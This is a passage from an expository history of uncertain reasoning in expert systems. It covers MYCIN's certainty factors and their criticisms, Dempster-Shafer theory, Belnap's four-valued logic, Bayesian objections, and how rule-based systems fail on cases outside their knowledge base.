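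The designers chose the cutoff of 0.2 empirically and used it mainly to save effort. If a rule's first condition has a factor of only 0.1, the rule can't contribute more than 0.1 to its conclusion, so checking the other conditions would waste time and might mean asking the doctor pointless questions. The team considered giving each rule its own cutoff but never did. Because certainty factors aren't probabilities, the cutoff didn't guarantee any particular error rate, whereas a confidence threshold in a well-calibrated system does.

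MYCIN prompted the doctor for laboratory results straight away, and if the doctor answered "unknown", it tried to infer the result from its rules. For matters of judgment, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first and prompted the doctor only if they were inadequate.

Doctors could also give partial answers. When MYCIN asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs, a doctor could enter 6 for clumps, 3 for chains and −8 for pairs, and the program stored these as 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8. Shortliffe points out that this gave the program much more information than an answer of "unknown" would have. The designers used whole numbers from −10 to 10 partly to discourage doctors from thinking of them as probabilities.

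### Clancey's objection to the cutoff

In February 1976 the team argued by email about the meningitis rules that Victor Yu, a physician, was writing. Yu had given some of the rules factors of only 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, which were too small to pass the cutoff alone. He intended several small clues to pass it together.

Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that MYCIN's own definitions classed anything up to 0.2 as not known, and asked how a rule that weak could be evidence of anything. He wrote, "To me, evidence gathered by a rule should be an all-or-nothing thing." He thought that if one clue needed support from another, the rule's author should name both in the same rule. Clancey had also found that changing a factor by as much as 0.2 didn't affect which rules ran, as long as the factor stayed above the cutoff. Below the cutoff, a difference of 0.05 could be decisive, although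 nobody had a clear idea of how 0.05 differed from 0.10.

Yu replied that the clues were independent, and that separate rules covered subtle cases that combined rules would miss. Yu was also willing to use a different cutoff. Jan Aikins, another member of the team, worried that precise definitions would invite disagreement from doctors elsewhere. Yu thought this was an advantage, because the team needed to know if another doctor had data that contradicted the rules.

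Within days Clancey had no objection to the cutoff itself and had found a more general problem, which a memo illustrated with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

When all three rules apply, the original formula gives 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71, which means leaving the umbrella at home. But Clancey would have put the combined evidence at +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in a season when both are unusual. The 1977 formula gives about −0.88, which is even further from his estimate. MYCIN's formulas worked only if each clue had the same significance regardless of the others, so Clancey's remedy was to write rules for combinations of clues, such as "summer, clouds and a forecast of rain".

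### How much the exact numbers mattered

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how sensitive MYCIN was to the values of its certainty factors. They ran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales. With five intervals, every factor became a multiple of 0.2, and with two, the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1. Clancey and Cooper kept the usual combining formula and did not round intermediate results.

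| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with different organisms, out of 10 | Cases with a different therapy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are also counted in the column before it, because MYCIN changed the therapy only when its list of likely organisms changed. With two intervals, the list changed for nine of the ten patients, but seven of the ten would still have received the same therapy.

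MYCIN's results were surprisingly stable when its certainty factors were rounded to a crude scale. With only two intervals, the most common factors in its rules, 0.8 and 0.2, round to 1 and 0, so strong evidence was treated as conclusive and much of the weak evidence was ignored.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons for the stability. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, so it seldom multiplied many factors together, and most conclusions depended on a single rule. One drug often works against many organisms, so the program could also be wrong about the organism and still recommend the right drug. The experiment suggests that rule writers did not need to worry about small differences between factors. For example, rounding to multiples of 0.2 removed Yu's steps of 0.05 without changing any therapy. But a program that had to name the organism would have done much worse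 on the coarsest scale.

### A blinded comparison with doctors

The same ten cases came from a comparison between MYCIN and human doctors, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases of infectious meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections.

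Eight people at Stanford who had no connection with MYCIN read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment. They were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Yu and colleagues added MYCIN's recommendations and the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged whether each prescription was equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They did not know who had written the prescriptions or that one came from a computer program.

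| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the therapy | Cases in which the therapy missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
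| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, but MYCIN finished only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The evaluators also disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

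The patients' actual treatment never missed a treatable organism either, but it used more drugs than MYCIN recommended. In eight cases the hospital's doctors had prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues regard the small number of cases as their study's main limitation. The study also tested the whole program, including several hundred detailed rules and a separate procedure for choosing drugs. Yu and colleagues credit much of MYCIN's success to its knowledge base, which was more comprehensive on meningitis than most physicians' knowledge. The scores show that MYCIN's advice was good, but not whether conclusions with a certainty factor of 0.8 were right more often than those with 0.5.

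### Adams's objection

By then the certainty factors had already attracted criticism. In 1976 Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that they can rank two hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the same evidence supports both of these:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability after | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |

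Hypothesis A is still more likely, but B has the higher certainty factor because the evidence changed its probability more. This matters because MYCIN used certainty factors to choose which organisms to treat, and a doctor making that choice needs to know what is most likely now. Adams noted that the problem would disappear if all the hypotheses started with the same probability.

Adams also found that most of the original method followed from ordinary probability theory if the pieces of evidence were independent, both among all patients and among those with the disease. This assumption severely limits the numbers an expert can consistently give. Suppose one patient in 11 has a disease, and a symptom with a measure of belief of 0.7 raises the probability to 8 in 11. Under Adams's assumption, a second symptom multiplies the probability by the same factor whether or not the first is present.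 That factor can't be more than 11/8, because the resulting probability can't exceed 1, so the second symptom's measure of belief has to be less than 0.04. MYCIN didn't warn experts about such limits.

### Heckerman and the independence assumption

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) shows another fault in the original definition. The order of the evidence can change the result, although Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted a method in which order made no difference. Heckerman's example starts with a hypothesis whose probability is 0.4, and adds evidence with a factor of 0.7 and evidence with a factor of −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. In the other order, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

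Heckerman showed that van Melle's revised combining formula, a practical repair to MYCIN, follows exactly from Bayes' theorem if the certainty factor is defined differently. His definition uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 if it is smaller. In van Melle's example, a factor of 0.999 means λ = 1,000 and a factor of −0.8 means λ = 0.2. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 200, which corresponds to a factor of 0.995.

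Combining certainty factors works only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition is very hard to meet when there are more than two possibilities. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from its speed, size and heat plume. These clues might be roughly independent for any one type of aircraft. But the other types range from small, fast fighters to large, slow transports, so among them size is also a clue to speed.

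When the independence assumption fails, MYCIN's formulas can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose radio, television and a newspaper all report that a nuclear accident has killed thousands of people, and each report has a certainty factor of 0.5. The formulas combine the three factors into 0.875, even if all three reports came from a single telephone interview.

Chains of rules can also go wrong, as Heckerman shows with a story about a burglar alarm. Dr. Watson, a practical joker, phones Mr. Holmes to say that the alarm at Holmes's house is ringing. Mrs. Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, also reports it. Their calls support "the alarm is ringing" with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95. A ringing alarm supports "burglary" with a factor of 0.99, so "burglary" gets 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

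Heckerman also supplies probabilities for the story, and with these figures a burglary is only about 0.16% likely after the two calls, not 94%. The calls make the odds of a burglary about 16 times higher, but the chance before them was 1 in 10,000.

Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Under MYCIN's method, the news strengthens the conclusion that the alarm is ringing, which in turn strengthens the conclusion that there was a burglary. But Heckerman's probabilities imply that the news should reduce the chance of a burglary to about 0.06%, because an earthquake would explain the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake is evidence against burglary doesn't solve the problem. If nobody had phoned, the news would have no bearing on whether there was a burglary, but the rule would still lower the certainty factor for burglary.

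Heckerman and Shwe (1993) later measured such errors in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, testing three methods on 20 difficult hospital cases with a medical knowledge base of about 600 diseases. One method, mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's combining formula, substantially overestimated the probabilities of diseases. When one disease explained a symptom, the method did not reduce the support for other diseases that could also explain it. In one case the patient had four disorders, but this method gave 43 of the 50 leading diseases a probability above 0.5. Another method, noisy-OR, gave only five diseases a probability that high. Its results agreed best with the final diagnoses overall, although it ranked the correct disease 74th, 116th and 212th in three of the cases.

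### The reply and a partial defence

MYCIN's designers accepted most of the criticism. Shortliffe had made several of the same points in a January 1976 memo, before Adams's paper appeared, and had outlined five alternatives. The most promising one required experts to estimate how probable each hypothesis was before considering any evidence. The team didn't build it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two or more.

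They argued that Adams's ranking problem mattered little in MYCIN's main task. There are many possible organisms, so each is improbable at first, which makes its certainty factor close to its probability after the evidence. For example, if evidence raises a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.7, its factor is about 0.697. MYCIN also recommended treatment for a group of leading candidates, so it did not have to pick the single best one. This defence doesn't apply to MYCIN's yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start with a probability of at least 0.5.

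Adams agreed that the method worked in MYCIN, probably because the chains of reasoning were short and the hypotheses simple, but thought it would fail in many other fields. Shortliffe eventually recommended replacing it. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman describe the method's theoretical and practical limits and favour belief networks, diagrams that show which uncertain statements depend directly on which others. Each statement has its own table of probabilities, and a program calculates the rest by the ordinary rules of probability. Heckerman's figures for the burglary come from such a network.

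Lucas (2001), in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, argues that researchers dismissed certainty factors too completely. He finds that noisy-OR, which many practical belief networks use, appears to be a reinvention of one of MYCIN's combining formulas. Suppose two diseases can each cause a fever, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and act independently. A patient with both diseases has no fever only if neither causes one, so the probability of a fever is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. MYCIN's formula also gives 0.95 when it combines certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9.

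Noisy-OR applies this arithmetic to causes of the same effect, which we can often reasonably assume act independently. MYCIN applied it to symptoms that point to the same disease, which are much more likely to be related. Its rules also required experts to reason from symptoms to diseases, although Heckerman notes that doctors are more comfortable judging how likely a disease is to produce a symptom. That likelihood is fairly stable, whereas the strength of a symptom as evidence depends on how common the disease is and what else could cause the symptom.

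## Telling lack of evidence from conflicting evidence

A certainty factor can't distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. If a program has no information about whether flight 205 is late, its belief and disbelief are both 0, so the factor is 0 − 0 = 0. If a passenger then reports a delay and the departure board shows the flight as on time, each with a weight of 0.5, the factor is 0.5 − 0.5, which is also 0. The difference matters because the user should look for evidence in the first case but needs to find out which report is wrong in the second.

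Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence by using more than one number, and Belnap's four-valued logic does so by adding truth values. Some Bayesians replied that ordinary probability was enough.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the basis of the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended it in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. A program that uses the theory starts with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right. It divides a total mass of 1 among sets of these answers. The mass on a set represents belief that the right answer is in that set, without indicating which answer it is.

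*The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Gordon and Shortliffe) uses the causes of a type of jaundice as an example. A simplified version includes three of the paper's four diseases: hepatitis (H), cirrhosis (C) and gallstones (G). Suppose one finding supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6 without favouring either. The program assigns 0.6 to {H, C} and the remaining 0.4 to {H, C, G}. Because the full set is certain to contain the answer, the 0.4 assigned to it directly represents ignorance. If 0.6 were the probability of "hepatitis or cirrhosis", the other 0.4 would have to go to gallstones.

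The program calculates two figures for any set A:

- Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A. It equals 1 − Bel(not A).

Here gallstones have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4, while hepatitis has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. The gap between the two figures is the mass that could still support the disease. Before there is any evidence, all the mass is on the full set, so every disease has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A Bayesian might instead give each disease a probability of 1/3, but would do the same after learning that each disease causes a third of cases.

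*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) treats the theory as a form of retrieval from relational tables. In a table where 60% of the rows give the disease as "hepatitis or cirrhosis" and the rest have a null, for example, belief is the share of rows that certainly match a query, and plausibility is the share that possibly match it.

### Combining three findings

Dempster's rule combines two findings by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning each product to the set of answers shared by the two sets that held those masses. Suppose a second finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, which puts 0.7 on {C, G} and 0.3 on the full set.

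| | {C, G}: 0.7 | {H, C, G}: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **{H, C}: 0.6** | {C}: 0.42 | {H, C}: 0.18 |
| **{H, C, G}: 0.4** | {C, G}: 0.28 | {H, C, G}: 0.12 |

Cirrhosis now has a belief of 0.42, although neither finding singled it out.

A third finding then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. Because {H} shares no answer with {C} or {C, G}, two of the new products cannot be assigned to any answer. These products are 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.336 and 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, and their sum, K = 0.56, measures the conflict. Dempster's rule discards this mass and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K, or 0.44, so that they total 1 again, a step called normalization. The mass on hepatitis, for example, is 0.8 × (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.24 before the division and about 0.55 after it.

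| Disease | Belief to plausibility, two findings | Belief to plausibility, three findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 0.30 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.45 |
| Gallstones | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.18 |

### The comparison with MYCIN

Gordon and Shortliffe worked out how MYCIN's conclusions would change if it used Dempster's rule. When two rules support the same organism, the result doesn't change. For example, factors of 0.4 and 0.7 combine to 0.82 under either method.

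MYCIN's revised formula and Dempster's rule give different results when rules disagree. Suppose one rule supports *Pseudomonas* with 0.4 and another opposes it with 0.8. MYCIN's formula gives −0.67, which doesn't show that there was any favourable evidence. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.12 for *Pseudomonas* and 0.71 against it, with 0.18 uncommitted. If both rules have the same strength *s*, MYCIN's result is 0, while Dempster's rule leaves a belief of *s*/(1 + *s*) on each side. For flight 205, with *s* = 0.5, this means one third for a delay, one third against and one third uncommitted. With no reports at all, the whole mass would be uncommitted, so Dempster's rule distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Gordon and Shortliffe preferred it for this reason.

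The separation is less clear when the conflicting sources are strong. If *s* is 0.99, each side gets about 0.497 and only 0.005 is uncommitted. A program would store almost the same figures for the toss of a fair coin, where no sources disagree. The disagreement showed only in K, which was 0.98 before normalization removed it. A program can avoid this loss by keeping K. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes a version of the rule that keeps K by leaving the conflicting mass on the empty set.

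Gordon and Shortliffe also wanted evidence to apply directly to groups of organisms. MYCIN's rules sometimes gave each member of a bacterial family its own certainty factor, based more on guesswork than on data. Doctors often choose a drug for the whole family without knowing which member is present, so assigning mass to the whole family would represent their knowledge better.

This flexibility requires a lot of computation, because a list of *n* answers has 2ⁿ subsets, more than a million for 20 answers. If every rule is for or against a single organism, a shortcut keeps the work proportional to the number of organisms, but rules about families of organisms would bring back the exponential growth. The theory also requires that only one answer be right. A patient can have several diseases at once, so a program covering 600 diseases might need a list of all 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations before forming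 any subsets.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh attacked Dempster's rule in a 1979 memo and again in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine the same patient. One puts 0.99 on meningitis, the other puts 0.99 on concussion, and each puts the remaining 0.01 on a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of their figures for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict, K, is therefore 0.9999, and normalization divides by 1 − K, which gives the tumour 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. The rule thus gives full belief to a diagnosis that both doctors considered very unlikely. Dezert, Tchamova and Han point out in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* that the result is the same if the doctors' figures are 0.9 and 0.1.

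Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that Zadeh had modelled the situation wrongly. Each doctor rules out the other's main diagnosis by giving it zero probability. If both doctors are completely reliable, only the tumour remains possible. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities and treated the doctors as independent would reach the same conclusion, so the example is not an argument against Dempster's rule in particular.

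One remedy is discounting, in which an analyst allows for unreliable sources by moving some of each source's mass to the full set before combining them. Moving just 1% of each doctor's mass lowers the tumour's belief from 1 to about 0.015 and gives meningitis and concussion about 0.49 each. This supports Haenni's diagnosis, but it also shows that the result can depend heavily on a small allowance that the analyst may have had to guess.

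*Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistical software package, replaces the assumption that both doctors are right with the assumption that at least one is. This assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of 0.02. *DSmT*, a paper advocating other combination rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original open. That is true, but the original doesn't state how reliable the doctors are, and no method can combine their opinions sensibly without some assumption about their reliability.

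Dezert and colleagues also discuss an example in which the problem doesn't depend on strong conflict. Suppose one doctor puts 0.6 on disease A and 0.4 on "A or B", while a second puts 0.8 on disease C, 0.1 on "A or B" and 0.1 on the full set. Dempster's rule returns exactly the first doctor's opinion. It would return the same result if the second doctor had put 0.1 on C and 0.8 on "A or B", even though the conflict K would fall from 0.8 to 0.1. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) concludes that high conflict can't be the whole explanation. The cause again seems to be a zero, since the first doctor has ruled out C and the second has no evidence to separate A from B.

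Dezert and colleagues then tested Zadeh's figures on an electronic circuit with a light for each of the three diagnoses and a branch for each doctor. With both branches switched on, the meningitis and concussion lights each received about 45% of the current and the tumour light about 10%. Dezert and colleagues took this as evidence against the rule, but currents add, so such a circuit was bound to produce an average. Averaging may not be right for opinions either. If two independent doctors each give meningitis 0.8, their average is still 0.8, even though their agreement could be a reason for more confidence.

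A better way to decide whether to discard conflict is to ask what a contradiction would mean in the case at hand. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, considers coded messages from a source known to be consistent. If two decoded messages contradict each other, that combination of decodings can't be right, so discarding it is reasonable. But in planning a construction project, a contradiction may mean that no schedule meets all the requirements. Normalization would hide this from the planner, who needs to know it.

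### Belnap's four values

In *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using information from several sources. Each source may be generally trustworthy, but none is infallible, so the computer may receive contradictory statements without anyone noticing. A computer using classical logic could then prove any statement. Belnap's computer instead records whether any source has affirmed each statement and, separately, whether any has denied it.

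| Value | Affirmed? | Denied? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No | The timetable lists flight 102 at gate B4 |
| False | No | Yes | The airline denies that flight 102 is full |
| Neither | No | No | Nobody has reported on the weather in Halifax |
| Both | Yes | Yes | A passenger reports that flight 205 is late, and the board shows it as on time |

These values describe what the computer has been told. "Both" doesn't mean that flight 205 is somehow late and on time.

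The computer works out the two columns of a compound statement separately. "Not" swaps them. "A and B" counts as affirmed if both A and B are affirmed, and as denied if either is denied. "Flight 205 is late and is not late" therefore has the value Both. A conclusion follows only if it counts as affirmed whenever the premises do. The contradiction counts as affirmed, but nobody has affirmed that it is snowing in Halifax, so the computer can't infer snow from the contradiction.

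A compound statement can still hide a conflict. "Flight 205 is late and it is snowing in Halifax" has the value False, because a source has denied the first part and no source has affirmed the second. A user who saw only this answer wouldn't know that the sources disagreed about the flight.

The four values can be ordered by truth or by information, and Console, Guagliardo and Libkin (2016) use both orders to study database queries in *Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics*. By truth, False is lowest and True is highest. By information, Neither is lowest and Both is highest, with True and False in between. SQL's three values have a similar information order, with "unknown" at the bottom, but none of them corresponds to Both. The paper adds a fourth value for a row that belongs in the answer under some values of a null but not others, so this value represents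 missing data rather than a conflict between sources.

Even four values may be too few when computers report to one another. Suppose one computer reports that a statement is True and another reports that it is Both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* explains that recording this as Both would lose information. A computer that kept every combination of the four possible reports would need 2⁴ = 16 values.

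Belnap's logic also doesn't distinguish strong evidence from weak. A passenger's guess counts as much as the departure board, and one typing error can turn a well-supported statement from True to Both. In a large database with many careless sources, a good share of the statements could be marked Both. Dempster-Shafer theory records the strength of evidence, although normalization can then erase the conflict.

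### The Bayesian case for one distribution

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that all such schemes were unnecessary. It defined a probability as a measure of belief in a statement given particular evidence. On this view, equal probabilities are a reasonable way to express ignorance, even though they change when evidence arrives.

Cheeseman's main example is a black box that produces decimal digits. Before seeing any digits, an observer gives a probability of 0.1 that the next one is 7. The observer then sees 10,000 digits. Each numeral makes up a tenth of them, and they follow no noticeable order. The observer still gives 7 a probability of 0.1, but no longer expects further digits to change it much. A distribution over the possible long-run rates of 7s expresses this difference. Its standard deviation is large at first and falls to about 0.003.

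The same method can show how thin the evidence is that half of an airline's flights run late. Suppose a program starts by treating every rate of lateness from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* flights, half of them late, its estimate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 / (n + 3)).

This is about 0.29 with no flights and 0.05 with 100. If the next flight is late, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.67 in the first case, but only to about 0.505 in the second.

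Cheeseman concludes that the decision determines how many numbers a program needs. A passenger who must choose now whether to rebook needs only the probability, because the spread around it doesn't change the best choice. A passenger who could wait for more information also needs a measure of how much that information might change the estimate. Always calculating a belief and a plausibility therefore often provides more than the decision requires, and sometimes less.

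This answers the objection that probability can't represent thin evidence, but conflicting reports about a single flight are harder to represent. The probability that flight 205 is late could be 0.5 both when there are no reports and when two reports disagree. To distinguish these cases, a program has to store the reports as well as the probability. Cheeseman accepts that a probability only summarizes the evidence and that a program should keep track of that evidence.

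Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop belief networks, raised a different objection in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* and extended it in 1990. He argued that Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence *proves* A, while decisions usually depend on the probability that A is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to rule out every other explanation. Pearl did find uses for the probability of proof, such as estimating how likely a shortage is to force a builder to change a design.

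Pearl also showed that belief functions can't express some common kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose flights 101 and 102 are each late half the time, but nobody knows how often they are late together. The two flights have four possible outcomes, any of which could have a probability of 0, so each should have a belief of 0. But "101 is late", "101 is on time", "102 is late" and "102 is on time" should each have a belief of 0.5. Each statement covers a different pair of outcomes, so each would need its own mass of 0.5. Those masses add up to 2, but the total must be 1. A set of probability distributions can represent this knowledge.

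### Where the two sides part

Some supporters of Dempster-Shafer theory, including Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (1992), interpret it as a generalized form of probability in which intervals represent ignorance, rather than as a rival to probability. The remaining disagreement is about evidence for which nobody has supplied probabilities. Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* explains that a Bayesian takes all the evidence into account and so needs a probability for every part of it, while a belief function leaves out the parts that have none.

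Suppose a passenger sends a message that flight 205 is late. There is a 0.8 chance that the passenger is reliable, in which case the message is sure to be true. Otherwise the passenger is careless, and the message is no evidence either way. Dempster-Shafer theory puts 0.8 on "late" and 0.2 on the full set, so "late" has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1.

A Bayesian also needs to know how often the flight is late and how often a careless passenger would report a delay. If the flight is late one time in five and careless passengers report a delay half the time, whatever the truth, the probability that it is late is

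(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

The 0.9 is the chance of such a message when the flight is late, and the 0.1 is the chance when it is on time. If the flight is late half the time, the answer rises to 0.90. When these rates are unknown, the Bayesian has to estimate them, and the estimates can affect the answer more than the message does. The belief function doesn't need these estimates. But if the flight is late only one time in five, its lower figure of 0.8 is too high, because a report of an unusual event is a reason to suspect that the passenger was careless.

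## Noticing that a case lies outside the knowledge base

Closed-world assumptions, nulls, certainty factors and belief functions all deal with gaps in knowledge about things a system can already represent. The timetable can mark flight 101's gate as missing but not the ferry's sailing time, because it has no field for ferries. A case is more dangerous when the system can represent it but its designers never planned for it. The system then applies its rules as usual and may reach a confident conclusion.

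McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limitations.

### Cholera, bicycles and spotted cars

McCarthy's example was MYCIN, which covered blood infections and meningitis. If a user reports that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy grants that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. Cholera kills through fluid loss, sometimes within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

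MYCIN's vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics but, as McCarthy points out, not illness or death. In effect, the program correctly identified which drug kills the organism. A certainty factor would not have helped, because none of the facts was in doubt.

MYCIN caught one kind of unfamiliar case. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium not on its list, it displayed "unrecognized response". McCarthy mentions *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which researchers understood only after MYCIN was finished. Checking a name against a list is simple and reliable, but it works only if the doctor knows the name, and a language model has no such list.

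Suppose the doctor doesn't know it and enters laboratory findings instead. *Legionella* bacteria are gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, which are the three conditions in MYCIN's rule for the Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor is sure of all three, the rule gives a factor of 0.8 to a family that *Legionella* doesn't belong to. (A real laboratory might not report all three, because these bacteria stain poorly.)

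Douglas Lenat, who spent decades trying to give computers common sense, used more extreme examples. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he told an audience that MYCIN, if asked to help treat a broken bicycle, would name the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) imagined a skin disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

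Neither example reports an actual run. MYCIN prompted for a patient's age, sex and symptoms and accepted only single words or standard phrases, so a user would have had to describe the bicycle as if it were a patient. But *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of a book by MYCIN's builders, reports a less absurd mistake of this kind that did happen. McCarthy entered a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, as coming from a male patient, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which prevented pointless questions, but the program evidently did not use that rule to check the source of a sample.

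### Domain closure and fixed lists

Reiter's closed-world rule denies facts about the things that a database names. Many answers also depend on domain closure, the assumption that the named things are all there are. Reiter relied on it when he treated the four listed teachers as all the teachers. For the timetable, it amounts to

∀x (flight(x) → x = 101 ∨ x = 102 ∨ x = 205 ∨ x = 310).

Suppose someone asks whether every flight leaves before 15:00. All four listed flights do, but "yes" follows only with domain closure, the assumption that no other flights exist. Without it, a program can conclude that flight 101 doesn't leave at 16:00 but can't rule out an unlisted fifth flight. Designers seldom write this assumption down, but a program that answers by going through its own list implicitly relies on it.

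Domain closure is sensible for an airline's own flights but risky for bacteria, because researchers keep finding new ones. A fixed list of diagnoses has the same effect. MYCIN chose from 120 organisms. Its rules linked evidence directly to only 25, and it reached the others through tables or the patient's earlier cultures. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, recommends their method only for problems that a designer can define in a "closed world", with a vocabulary that covers the problem but stays reasonably small.

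MYCIN could leave an organism unidentified if nothing on the list resembled it. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the builders' book, a value stayed unknown if no rule established it. *Legionella* is a harder case because it resembles organisms that the rules do cover.

Methods that divide a fixed total probability among the listed answers are more likely to miss a case that lies outside the knowledge base. Suppose a program assigns equal starting probabilities to three diseases, A, B and C, and is then given a finding that is rare in all of them. The table compares its conclusions with those of a program that also has an "other" category, with a starting probability of 10%.

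| Disease | Chance of the finding | Result with three diseases | Result if "other" produces the finding 30% of the time | Result if "other" produces it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 91% | 16% | 79% |
| B | 0.1% | 4.5% | 1% | 4% |
| C | 0.1% | 4.5% | 1% | 4% |
| Other | – | – | 82% | 13% |

Without the "other" category, the program assigns disease A a probability of 91%, even though only one patient in 50 with that disease has the finding. Adding the category lets the program detect that nothing on its list fits well. But the result depends heavily on how often unlisted diseases produce the finding, which a designer can only guess. The category also helps little when an unlisted disease looks just like a listed one. It would not have changed the advice about cholera, because the program had the right organism.

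### Rule models in TEIRESIAS

Some designers tried to find gaps before a program was used on patients. Randall Davis's TEIRESIAS, from 1976, helped experts correct MYCIN's knowledge base. An expert could review a diagnosis, trace a wrong conclusion to the rules behind it and change them. TEIRESIAS also built "rule models" from the existing rules. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* that a model recorded, among other things, which conditions MYCIN's rules used to reach a given type of conclusion. When someone added a rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with the model and suggested conditions that the new rule might be missing.

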